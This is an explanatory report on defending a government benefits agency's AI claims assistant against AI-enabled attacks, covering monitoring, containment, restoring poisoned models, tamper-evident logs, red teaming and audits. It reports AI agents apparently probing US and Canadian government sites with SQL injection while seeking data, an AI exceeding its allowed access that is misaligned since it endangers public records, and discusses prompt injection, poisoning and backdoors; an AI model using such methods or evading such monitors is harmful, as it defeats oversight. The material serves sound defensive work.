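In an agentic offensive framework, a language model directs AI agents that carry out stages of an attack, such as finding exposed machines, trying passwords and exploring a network. People still choose the targets and oversee the operation, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026). The best-known tool is ARTEX. Its developer closed the source code on 8 October, but people had already copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Centre's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026).

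CISA says these tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions but don't change attackers' tactics or the weaknesses they exploit. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) similarly describes hacking groups using ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as scanning networks and attacking credentials. The usual precautions therefore still help, and much of CISA's advice is to patch promptly, limit permissions and keep systems off the public internet where possible.

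The greater scale matters most to small agencies. Attackers who can handle ten targets a month will probably ignore a small benefits office, but those with a tool that works on hundreds at once have less reason to be selective. They can also use such tools to reach many victims through a shared supplier. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that a group it calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up a compromise involving ConnectWise, whose software IT contractors use to reach their clients' machines. The group then abused application credentials in its victims' Microsoft 365 systems.

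### Which attacks involved AI

Many governments disclosed breaches that autumn, and the evidence that AI played a part varies. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists recent breaches at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the AI-driven tools had affected. Officials in Canada and Europe were more specific about individual attacks, according to *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026). The British prime minister called an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) AI-enabled, citing the speed and nature of the activity, according to *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

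| Incident | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|
| US federal, state and local bodies, number undisclosed | CISA observed the tools while responding |
| European Commission, first detected on 22 October | The Commission called the attack AI-assisted |
| Canadian government networks, disclosed on 30 November | The foreign minister said AI-enabled tools appeared to be involved |
| DWP, detected on 26 November | The prime minister inferred it from the attack's speed and nature |
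| The US departments that Greig lists | Only that the breaches became public at about the same time |

Timing alone is poor evidence that AI was involved, since large governments suffer breaches in ordinary months too. Speed is somewhat better evidence, but ordinary scripts can also try thousands of passwords a minute. Counting every breach that autumn would therefore overstate the role of AI, while counting only confirmed cases would probably miss some attacks that used it.

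As far as anyone has disclosed, these attacks used AI against ordinary government systems. CISA and the Canadian, British and European authorities have not publicly identified an AI pipeline as the target of any of them. The attacks still matter for the claims assistant because it runs on ordinary government systems. An intruder with administrator access to the agency's cloud could edit the policy library or replace the model without using prompt injection.

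### AI agents that probed government websites

In some cases there may have been no attacker. *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents appear to have tried to hack the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada while trying to access public data. Researchers linked some of the agents to OpenAI. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its advanced models may have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

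An agent probably tries SQL injection because it cannot get a record through the search page, and injection is another way to get it on badly built sites. Even without malice, an agent whose injection succeeds may read or change the same records as a criminal could. A monitoring system should therefore react to what a visitor does, and investigators should judge intent.

The benefits agency could also be the source of such an incident. Suppose a caseworker asks the claims assistant to confirm a claimant's rent, and the housing department's site returns an error. An assistant with open internet access might start probing the site. CISA advises organisations to look for outgoing traffic that differs from a system's normal operation. This advice is mainly meant to catch intruders, but the same check would reveal the assistant's probing.

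### Three hours against sixteen

According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, some of Storm-0940's intrusions took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. These were the fast cases in a campaign against hundreds of organisations, and the average may be much longer. Business of Tech (2026) cites a case from Unit 42, the incident response team at security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker with AI agents completed a ransomware intrusion in under ten hours, compared with about two weeks for a human crew, and left the victim an eighty-page security audit.

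Suppose an attacker chooses the benefits agency as a target at 4 pm on a Thursday and the monitoring software raises an alert at 5 pm. If the attacker is as fast as Storm-0940 was in those cases, they will have privileged access by 7 pm. By the time an employee reads the alert at 9 am on Friday, the attacker will have controlled the cloud account for 14 hours. If the software had automatically revoked the suspicious credential ten minutes after the alert, the attacker would have lost it at 5.10 pm, nearly two hours before they could have gained privileged access. This works only if the software revokes the right credential and the attacker does not have another.

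Limiting how much the assistant can do in an hour also reduces the damage. The agency's 400 letters a day normally lead to about 160 changes to case files an hour, so it could set a limit of 200. A manipulated assistant making one false change every second would reach that limit within four minutes.

| Response | False changes with no limit | False changes with a limit of 200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
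| Someone reads the alert after 16 hours | 57,600 | 3,200 |
| Software revokes access after ten minutes | 600 | 200 |

Automatic revocation creates extra work for staff because most alerts will be false. Suppose the rule raises three false alarms a week, and each one stops the assistant for two working hours while someone checks it. About 107 letters arrive in two hours, and the assistant saves 15 minutes on each, so each false alarm adds about 27 hours of staff work, or roughly 4,200 hours over a year. If the software revokes only the credential for the case that triggered the alarm, each false alarm adds 15 minutes of work for one caseworker, or 39 hours a year in total.

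Narrow revocation is also harder to abuse. If one strange letter could shut down the whole assistant, anyone who learned the rule could take it offline by sending one. The agency can stop single sessions automatically and keep a trained person on duty, including at night, to decide on anything wider. It could still shut down the whole assistant automatically when there is clear evidence of a larger intrusion, such as an unapproved administrator account, because waiting for the duty officer to respond may be worse than a few hours without the assistant.

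### What to monitor

For now, many AI-driven attacks are fairly easy to detect. According to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), attackers who use AI tools trade stealth for speed. CISA therefore recommends watching for high-volume bursts of activity and disabled security tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects these attacks to become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improves.

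A burst detector would also miss a single letter written to attack the AI system itself. To catch such a letter, the agency has to monitor the parts of the pipeline that an ordinary security team may not record.

| What to record | Possible sign of an attack | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hundreds of nearly identical letters | A charity has published a template |
| Retrieved sources | A new page that suddenly appears in many answers | The policy has changed |
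| Tool calls | A request for a file unrelated to the letter | Two members of a household have linked claims |
| Model version | A hash or version number that nobody approved | The supplier announced an update late |
| Outputs | A jump in recommended approvals | Rents have risen, so more people qualify |

These records are much more useful if every item carries the same case number. An investigator can then see that a letter arrived, the assistant retrieved two policy pages, and it next requested an unrelated person's file. Each event might look ordinary in a separate log. CISA advises organisations to copy their logs to a separate system protected from tampering. The agency should also treat a stopped log as an alarm, since an intruder may have switched it off.

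Tool calls are the easiest of the five to check automatically, because the agency can write exact rules for them, such as the ban on a letter changing another claimant's bank account. Model versions are also easy to check if the agency holds the model file. If it rents the model over the internet, it has to rely on the version number the supplier reports and on regular test questions.

Unusual outputs are harder to judge. Suppose the assistant normally recommends approval for 70% of the 400 letters, or 280 a day. If the letters are independent, the standard deviation is

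√(400 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 9.2

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the daily average would sound at 308 approvals, which would happen by chance less than once a year. A fraudster who turned ten refusals a day into approvals would usually stay below it. Over 20 working days, however, the fraud would add 200 approvals to an expected 5,600. The standard deviation for that period is only about 41, so the total would be nearly five standard deviations too high and easy to detect. The agency should therefore check both daily and monthly totals, though a monthly check will also detect genuine changes in who is applying.

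### Containing an attack on the claims assistant

Suppose the duty officer learns that the assistant has been changing bank details on the wrong files, but doesn't yet know whether the cause is a letter, a planted policy page, a stolen password or the model. The following steps limit the damage in each case.

1. Revoke the credentials. The officer cancels every key that the assistant uses, including those that other applications hold on its behalf. Resetting caseworkers' passwords would not have been enough against Storm-0940, which abused application credentials. The case system must also reject keys that it issued earlier and that have not yet expired.
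2. Disconnect the tools. The assistant can no longer change files or send messages, whatever the model writes. If the officer is confident that its answers are still sound, caseworkers can keep using it to draft letters. Otherwise they should stop using it altogether.
3. Freeze updates. Nobody installs a new model, edits the policy library or rebuilds the search index, so the evidence stays as it was and no further poisoned material gets in. The freeze should include the automatic deletion of old snapshots. It should exempt urgent security patches.
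4. Isolate the shared service. If the fault may lie in the model or cloud that other departments also use, the central team disconnects it from all of them.
5. Warn other agencies. The warning should give the model version, the time of the first false change and the text of any malicious letter, so that others can search for them. The housing department and the tax office also need a list of the files that may be wrong.

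Staff should save copies of the server's memory and disks before they restart or rebuild anything, because a restart erases the memory and may destroy evidence of how the intruder got in. CISA recommends practising this in advance. Staff should also send the warning by a route that does not depend on the affected systems, such as by telephone using numbers kept on paper, because an intruder may be able to read the agency's email.

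Isolating the shared service is the hardest of these decisions because it stops twenty agencies' assistants to protect them from something that may affect only one. Suppose isolation lasts a day and costs each agency a day of service, or 20 agency-days in all. If the attack is real and spreads, each agency needs six days to recover, or 120 agency-days. The central team should isolate the service if

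p × 120 > 20

where p is the probability that the attack will spread without isolation. The threshold is one in six. The team should therefore often disconnect a service that later turns out to be clean, and a government that punishes its staff for this will teach them to wait.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to decide before an attack who can isolate an account, application, network or service, and to rehearse incidents that unfold within hours instead of days. In the United States, CISA recommends authorising named people to carry out containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested. The twenty agencies using the shared service would have to agree on one duty officer who can disconnect them all at any hour without first calling their directors.

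Outside help may also be slow to arrive. Incident response firms saw between 30% and 100% more breaches in November than a year earlier, according to figures Greig cites from Reuters. The agency should therefore be able to handle the first few hours of containment with its own staff.

### Restoring the model, index and dataset

To recover from an attack, investigators look for the date of the earliest sign of tampering, and the agency restores versions from before then. Staff load the model whose hash they approved, replace the policy library with an older snapshot and build a new search index from that snapshot. They should not restore a saved index without checking it, since it may contain text that is no longer in the library. If the letters used for fine-tuning were poisoned, the agency needs a model trained before the poisoning, or it must train a new one on a clean set.

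Staff then test the restored assistant on an isolated machine, using the agency's made-up claims. They give it new credentials and reconnect its tools one at a time, starting with the read-only ones. They also have to close the route the intruder used, or they may soon have to repeat the recovery.

Snapshots don't help if the tampering is older than all of them, for instance if the poison stayed hidden for 60 days and the agency keeps copies for 30. Even when a clean snapshot remains, it can expire during the investigation. If staff discover poison that is 25 days old and the software keeps deleting snapshots after 30 days, the last clean copy disappears five days later.

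Keeping every daily copy for a year would be expensive, so the agency can instead keep daily copies for 30 days and monthly copies for a year, or about 42 copies instead of 365. It would then still have a clean copy in the 60-day case. That copy may predate the poisoning by up to a month, so policy staff would have to re-enter and check each genuine change made after it was taken. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises organisations to keep tested backups offline or otherwise protected, because an intruder with administrator access might delete ordinary ones.

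If no clean copy remains, the agency has to rebuild. It can check the policy library against the original legislation, which would take 670 hours of reading, or about 18 working days for five officers. It can replace a poisoned fine-tuned model with the supplier's general model, though the drafts will be less accurate. But if the backdoor was in the supplier's model from the beginning, no snapshot of that model is clean, and the agency needs a different one.

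Staff also need to correct the false decisions, which may be the largest job. In 60 days the assistant would process about 17,000 letters. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take nearly 2,900 hours. If the logs show that the assistant retrieved the poisoned page for only 2% of them, staff can start with about 340 letters and finish those in 57 hours. An agency that did not record which sources the assistant retrieved could not narrow the review this way.

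### What happened at Britain's benefits department

The DWP attack is a real case to compare with the benefits agency, though nobody has said it affected an AI system. The department detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline as a precaution (Pylas (2026), *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). By Friday morning it had announced that regular benefit and pension payments would continue as normal (DWP (2026)).

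The online service for Universal Credit, a major benefit, returned six days after the attack, while pension and disability payment services were still offline, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that the department had warned access might be intermittent at first. According to Bureau of AI, the government moved 600 civil servants to telephone lines in the meantime, and some claimants reported missed or late payments despite the department's assurance.

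The department seems to have contained the attack quickly, and it found no evidence that anyone had taken personal details. Most of the visible disruption came from containing it. A fallback for regular payments covers only part of what claimants need. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* gives guidance on backdating new claims, reporting changes and avoiding sanctions (cuts to a benefit for breaking its conditions) while the systems are down. The woman who has moved house and works fewer hours would still have received a payment that week, but it might have been the wrong amount.

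### GAO's options for fallback and human authorisation

GAO's November 2026 assessment gives policymakers a menu of 16 options. They concern AI that defenders use for cybersecurity, such as intrusion detection tools, but several also make sense for a public service. The assessment drew on published research, interviews and a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities.

One option is a "deterministic" fallback, which follows strict rules and gives predictable results. Under GAO's definition, an organisation can switch to the fallback when an AI system is unavailable, fails or produces results inconsistent with its purpose. The last condition matters for the claims assistant because a manipulated assistant may keep running normally. The agency should decide beforehand what would trigger the switch, for example two confirmed changes to the wrong claimant's file in one day.

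The fallback also has to fit the number of staff. Suppose a letter takes five minutes with the assistant and 20 without it. Five caseworkers can handle 400 letters a day with the assistant but only about 112 by hand, so a backlog of 1,440 would build up in five working days. If a quarter of the letters concern urgent matters, such as rent due this month, those 100 letters would take about 33 hours a day, which five people can just manage. A simple set of rules could then cover the rest:

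- existing claimants continue to receive their last correct payment
- anyone who reports having no money gets a fixed emergency sum, which the agency adjusts later
- letters about changed circumstances keep their date of arrival, so that nobody loses money through the delay
- nobody faces a sanction for failing to use a service that is offline

Under these rules, the agency will overpay some people and underpay others. It can correct most of these errors later, but a claimant who loses her home cannot wait for a correction. The agency also needs a record of the "last correct payment" that the attack has not altered, such as a protected copy of the payment file from before the first false change.

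Another of GAO's options is to require human authorisation for consequential cybersecurity actions that an AI system initiates. If a model could disconnect the shared service by itself, an attacker might trick it into doing so. But applying this requirement too broadly would bring back the 16-hour delay. The agency can avoid both problems by having an official approve a fixed, narrow rule in advance. The software may revoke one case's credential after ten minutes because a person has already authorised exactly that action and it is easy to reverse. An AI tool that recommends disconnecting twenty agencies would have to telephone the duty officer for authorisation.

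GAO also suggests restricting autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions until it is certified. Nondeterministic systems, such as generative models, may give different answers to the same input. Under this restriction, the claims assistant could keep drafting letters but could not decide payments. However, certification depends on tests that predict how a model will behave under attack, and existing tests do this only partly.

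### Keeping the skills that the fallback needs

A manual fallback works only if staff can still do the work by hand. A caseworker who joined after the agency introduced the assistant may never have calculated a housing payment herself, and experienced colleagues forget the exceptions. GAO lists sustaining workers' skills in current cybersecurity practices as an option, and the same concern applies to benefits work.

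The agency could have caseworkers handle 5% of letters without the assistant. That is 20 letters a day, or four for each of the five caseworkers, and takes about five extra hours of work a day in total. This is a lot of work for something that may never be needed, but the agency can also run the same letters through the assistant separately and compare the results. If the two begin to disagree more often, either the caseworkers are losing their skills or something has changed in the assistant. Caseworkers must decide before they see the assistant's draft, or the comparison will show little.

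An occasional full rehearsal would test what daily practice does not. The agency could switch off the assistant and email together for one morning and see whether staff can find the paper forms, reach the duty officer and make an emergency payment. This will delay some letters, so the agency should avoid the days before payments are due.

### Fast patching and stable service

Faster attacks give agencies a reason to patch sooner, but hurried patches can interrupt services and may have caused some of the outages of November 2026. Canadian officials warned that public websites might go offline while they installed security fixes, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said this often happens because governments now have to act much faster (ABC News).

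A rough comparison helps in deciding whether to patch immediately or test first. Suppose an immediate patch has a 2% chance of stopping the claims assistant for a day, while a week of testing leaves a 0.5% chance that an attacker exploits the flaw and causes a six-day outage.

| Choice | Expected loss of service |
|---|---|
| Patch today | 0.02 × 1 day = 0.02 days |
| Test for a week first | 0.005 × 6 days = 0.03 days |

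The costs of waiting and of patching today are close, so the decision depends on the particular flaw. If attack tools doubled the weekly risk to 1%, waiting would cost three times as much as patching today. The comparison leaves out stolen records, which make waiting worse. Even an urgent patch should still go to one or two of the twenty agencies first, because a faulty update can cause widespread outages, as CrowdStrike's did.

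The agency can sometimes avoid choosing between the two. If immediate patching isn't feasible, CISA suggests removing the vulnerable system from the network or adding another protection. For example, the agency could disconnect the claims assistant's tools for a day while staff test the patch. The assistant could still draft letters, but an intruder could not use it to change files. Having a fallback that staff have practised also makes it easier to patch quickly, because if a patch fails, some routine letters are delayed but urgent payments still go out.

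## Auditing the whole pipeline when evidence may be false

To judge whether the claims assistant is safe enough to keep running, an auditor relies on the records its safeguards leave, such as logs, signed approvals, test reports and certificates. But an intruder who controls a server can edit its logs, and a manager who fears a bad result can backdate a form. The auditor therefore needs to know who could have changed each record and what would expose the change.

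### Three activities called an audit

People use the word "audit" for three activities that give quite different assurance. The first is checking a control's design and implementation, meaning whether a suitable safeguard exists and whether staff have switched it on. The second is checking its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it works in daily use. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) covers both. The third is red teaming, in which security testers attack the system as an adversary would.

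If a rule requires a caseworker to approve any change to bank details, an auditor can check that the control exists by reading the rule and finding the setting in the case system. This may take an hour and would reveal a missing control, but it can't show whether caseworkers read what they approve.

To test the control, the auditor submits 60 changes, ten of them plainly false. Suppose all 60 reach caseworkers, who approve one of the false ones. The auditor now has a rough measure of how well the control handles cases like these, but not cases that nobody thought to include.

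A red team might ignore the approval screen and discover that an old account from a software trial can change bank details directly. One success proves that a route exists. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, attackers with more time or different skills might still succeed. The agency should first check that the control is switched on, since this costs less than paying skilled attackers to find out.

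### Setting the scope

The auditor begins by listing everything the claims assistant depends on, including the model supplier, the contractor that fine-tuned the model, the shared cloud and the central team that manages it. The list should also include the housing department and the tax office, because their systems read the assistant's notes. The auditor can start from the agency's own inventory but should also check invoices, network traffic and staff accounts, which may reveal a tool that somebody forgot or deliberately left out.

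Shared suppliers are hard to examine. If twenty agencies each send the same model supplier a questionnaire, they will probably all get the same document back. They would learn more by paying jointly for one thorough examination. But if the joint auditor misses a flaw, all twenty will rely on the same mistaken result, so a different auditor should do the next examination. The audit report should also list any part that nobody could examine, or readers will assume that it passed.

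### Tracing one decision

Suppose the woman who moved house now receives a smaller housing payment. The auditor traces that decision back to its sources:

1. Find the payment in the bank's records and match it to her case file.
2. Identify the change that set the new amount, with its time and the credential that made it.
3. Use the case number to retrieve her letter, the policy passages, the model's output and the caseworker's approval.
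4. Compare the passages with that day's snapshot of the policy library, and with the regulation itself.
5. Compare the model's hash with the approved one, and find out which old letters the contractor used for fine-tuning.
6. Recalculate the payment by hand.

The auditor should choose the case, preferably from the bank's records, because the agency might offer one with perfect paperwork. Any step the auditor cannot complete is a finding. For example, if the log records the model version only as "latest", nobody can establish which model wrote the draft.

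Working backwards from a decision will not reveal deleted records, because the auditor can only start from decisions that left a record. The auditor should therefore also work forwards from a record the assistant does not control, such as the post room's count of scanned letters. If the post room scanned 400 letters on Tuesday and the assistant's logs contain 397, someone has to account for the other three.

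### Who could have falsified each record

| Evidence | Who could have falsified it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Managers who report on their own systems | Invoices, contracts and network traffic |
| Signed approvals | Staff who fill in old forms before the audit, or anyone with a stolen key | Dates in a system that those staff cannot edit |
| Security settings | IT staff who tighten them for the audit | A second look on an unannounced date |
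| Activity logs | An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights | The bank's records, and a hash held elsewhere |
| Reported model version | The supplier, the cloud provider or whoever controls the server | Attestation, or a hash that the auditor computes |
| Data provenance | The contractor, or an intruder using its account | The original document, from whoever first issued it |
| Supplier's test results | The supplier, by leaving out bad runs | New tests that the auditor writes and runs |
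| Interviews with caseworkers | Staff who fear blame | Deliberately false requests, to see what staff do |

Two records are independent only if no single person or password can change both. A statement from the IT manager and a log that the IT manager can edit are therefore little better than one piece of evidence. The auditor should copy records directly from the system where possible, because whoever prepares a spreadsheet for the auditor can leave out rows that reveal problems.

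### Tamper-evident logs

A log becomes much harder to falsify if each entry is tied to all the earlier ones. For every new entry, the software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log has 10,000 entries and an intruder rewrites entry 500, which recorded a change to somebody's bank account. This changes h₅₀₀, which changes h₅₀₁, and so on up to h₁₀₀₀₀. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored hashes from entry 500 onwards. The same check exposes a deleted entry, an inserted one or two that have swapped places.

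However, an intruder with full control of the log can recompute the last 9,501 hashes too, which takes a laptop less than a second and makes the false chain consistent. The intruder could also cut off the last hundred entries, leaving a shorter chain with no visible fault.

Another body must therefore hold the latest value. The agency could send it every hour to the national audit office, which would store it with the time and never overwrite it. The value is typically only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about claimants. If the intruder rewrites entry 500, the recomputed chain will not match the value at the audit office. The agency's administrators must have no access to the office's copy, because an intruder could use the same stolen password to alter a copy kept in the agency's cloud account.

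Entries written in the hour since the last deposit remain exposed, so a busy system should deposit its value more often. A mismatch also doesn't show what caused it, and the cause could be a faulty disk. More importantly, the chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If an intruder makes the assistant record "caseworker approved" when no caseworker did, the chain will preserve the false entry, so the auditor still has to compare it with the case system's own record of who was logged in.

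### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the auditor sends 300 malicious letters to a test copy of the assistant and it resists them all. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditor finds the highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 300, the upper limit is about 1%. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*, and the same arithmetic gives the sample sizes for finding poisoned documents. The limit has 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were above 1%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean tests.

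Even with a limit of 1%, some attacks could still succeed, because an attacker can send hundreds of letters. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the 300 letters are minor variations on one idea, they may provide little more evidence than a single letter. An adaptive attacker looks for letters unlike the ones that failed, which is why defences with near-zero failure rates on old attacks have done badly against new ones.

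Selective reporting can make the result meaningless. If the assistant fails 1% of the time and its supplier runs the 300 tests twenty times with new letters each time, the supplier has about a 63% chance of getting at least one clean run to show the auditor. The auditor should therefore run the tests, or at least have the supplier register the number of runs beforehand. If the assistant fails on one of the 300 letters, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%. Fixing that flaw and counting the other 299 as a clean test would be cheating, because the changed system needs a new set of tests.

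### Attacking the assistant

The red team's testers should start with different levels of access. One can act as a claimant who can only send letters, another can have a caseworker's password, and a third can have the fine-tuning contractor's access. They work on a copy of the system with made-up claimants. The agency defines success in advance, for example as changing the wrong person's bank account. It must test a few things on the live service, such as whether the duty officer answers the telephone at 3 am.

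The red team should also attack the evidence. For example, a tester might delete a log entry or replace the model file without telling the auditors checking the records. If the auditors don't notice, their other findings deserve less confidence.

AI is making it cheaper to search for flaws in government systems. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government found more than 400 vulnerabilities in events where departments tested frontier models. In December, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reported that AI-powered testing under Project Dromos had exposed more than 1,300 in 18 departments, an average of about 72 each. Testers who search harder find more flaws, so the higher figure does not show that British systems got worse between June and December. Neither total shows how many flaws remain,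 and both count a trivial flaw the same as one that exposes every claimant's file.

### Reporting and retesting

For each finding, the audit report should state the evidence, how somebody could have falsified it, who must fix the problem and by when. It should separate confirmed facts from the agency's statements. "The agency told us it deletes old accounts" is much weaker evidence than "we tried 50 old accounts and none worked". The public version can describe a serious weakness without explaining how to exploit it.

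The auditor then checks the repair. If the red team succeeded with a letter in Welsh, a hurried fix might block only that letter, so the retest should include new letters that use the same trick. It should also confirm that the corrected version is now running.

Governments often neglect this step. In July 2025 GAO criticised the US Social Security Administration for leaving 11 recommendations on cyber security and IT management unresolved (Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity failures leave US Social Security data at risk*). In Britain, the central security team had agreed improvement plans with departments by August 2024 but by November had not asked them for progress updates, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

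### GAO's AI Accountability Framework

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out an accountability framework for AI in government, with 31 key practices under four principles. Each practice includes questions to ask, and procedures for auditors and outside assessors.

| Principle | What it covers | A question about the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (9 practices) | Goals, roles, skills, risk management and compliance | Who may switch it off at night? |
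| Data (8) | Sources, reliability, bias, security and dependencies | Where did the fine-tuning letters come from? |
| Performance (9) | Tests of each component and of the whole system | Do its accurate summaries lead to correct payments? |
| Monitoring (5) | Drift, records of corrections and expanded use | How far may its approval rate move before someone investigates? |

The framework is a good basis for scoping an audit because it covers individual components, the whole system and dependencies between data streams. It is less useful for detecting deception. It mainly addresses responsible use, and only one of its 31 practices, "Security and privacy", has security in its title. An auditor would need to combine it with GAO's controls manual and a red team.

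GAO does not appear to have published a newer edition of the framework, and it still recommended the framework's practices to the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025 testimony. The controls manual is more current, since its June 2026 revision replaced the 2024 version. The framework predates the widespread use of AI agents, so an auditor should add questions about tools, credentials and hidden instructions.

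### Authorisation to operate and continuous monitoring

An *authorisation to operate* is a responsible official's formal decision, after a security assessment, that a government system may run. According to *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture, the department's official reviews the security documents, specifies any changes, authorises the system and accepts the remaining risk. Staff must then monitor the system continually and keep its documents in a central database.

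The authorisation decision should describe exactly which system it covers. For the claims assistant, it should record the model's hash, the connected tools, the permissions and the kinds of letter the assistant may handle. If the supplier installs a new model a month later, the decision the official signed no longer describes the system in use. Policy staff may edit the library every day, so a full reassessment after every change would be impractical. The agency could let routine edits go through the usual two approvals, but require new tests for a new model and a new authorisation if the assistant gains the power to change bank details.

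Monitoring also needs consequences, or it may only produce charts that nobody has to act on. The authorisation could be suspended automatically if the server runs an unapproved model, if the log does not match the audit office's value, or if the agency misses a retest. Caseworkers would then use the fallback until the official decided what to do. An automatic rule is useful because an official who has promoted the assistant may hesitate to switch it off.

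### NIST's proof and its limits

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supports moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updates. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts work by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev, a NIST scientist, published the final version in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

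The paper considers a policy Π that blocks some prompts, and a checker C that returns 1 only if a statement T is true and p is a valid proof of it. The main theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement T for which

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

It assumes that prompts can be of any length, that computing power is unlimited and that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts. The proof follows an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

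1. Choose a number n, and let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T must therefore be true for some of the infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm T for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker confirmed one, and output that prompt.
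4. Writing n inside this search program takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. It outputs a prompt that supposedly no such short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm T.

This argument establishes a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from it. T concerns how long a program must be to output x, not whether x is harmful or gets past the filter, and x comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. For example, a filter that rejected every letter to a benefits agency would be useless, but it would stop every attack by letter, and the theorem would still hold for it.

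A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length, but its proof has further gaps. In one of the proof's two cases, T is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not confirm T, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm.

The other case may not arise with a large filter. A million-token prompt contains about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits, so a program only slightly longer than that can print it. But the search program must contain the filter, and a filter with 1 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. Any n larger than the search program would then be far too large for T to be true of any prompt that fits.

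The practical claim is probably still right for assistants that do useful work. The evidence for it comes from experiments, such as the competition in which attackers hijacked agents built on all 13 models. The theorem is also a poor argument for continuous monitoring. Adding a rule to a finite set produces another finite set, so the theorem still applies after an update. Vassilev says only that updating the policy with newly discovered prompts "may be effective".

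A better reason to reject one-time approval is that the evidence behind it goes out of date as suppliers replace models, staff edit libraries and attackers learn. NIST's announcement recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates, and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it. Limiting damage, for example through strict permissions, is probably the most reliable part.

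### What published audits have found

USDA OIG reported in May 2026 that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses (89%) began operating without authorisation. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, leaving seven with both the authorisation and the documents. The department had put adoption ahead of security controls. Without an authorisation, management has no assurance that a system's controls are in place, although the system may still be secure.

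Even the figure of 82 is uncertain. The inspectors could not verify the list because it relied entirely on staff reporting their own systems once a year. USDA still met four of the seven federal requirements that the inspectors reviewed. It had published an inventory and a strategy, appointed a chief AI officer and written a compliance plan, but it had not updated its policies, written one on generative AI or put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact systems. An audit that checked only whether documents existed would therefore have been too favourable. The department accepted all four of the inspectors' recommendations and gave completion dates between June and December 2026.

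Self-assessment can be misleading, as the British government's experience shows. Before 2023 it relied on departments' own reports to estimate that 25% of its organisations met minimum security standards. The National Audit Office called this data limited and subjective. The government then introduced GovAssure, in which independent reviewers check a department's assessment of its critical systems. The example report from GovAssure (2026) sets out good practice, areas for improvement and specific recommendations.

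In the scheme's first year, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. The reviewers found that several basic controls, including monitoring and planning for attacks, were at low levels of maturity. GovAssure excluded outdated "legacy" systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments had at least 228 legacy systems, and rated 63 of them as having a high likelihood and impact of operational and security problems.

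Oversight of military AI in the United States is also uneven. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Defense Department, recorded 378 AI uses and recommended clearer roles and action on staffing. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said their AI use had no requirements that matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). GAO selected the ten cases, so these proportions can't be applied to all 378.

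FedScoop reported in 2026 that the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general had found that clinical staff received generative AI chat tools without proper oversight. The department had limited ability to monitor errors, which created risks for patients.

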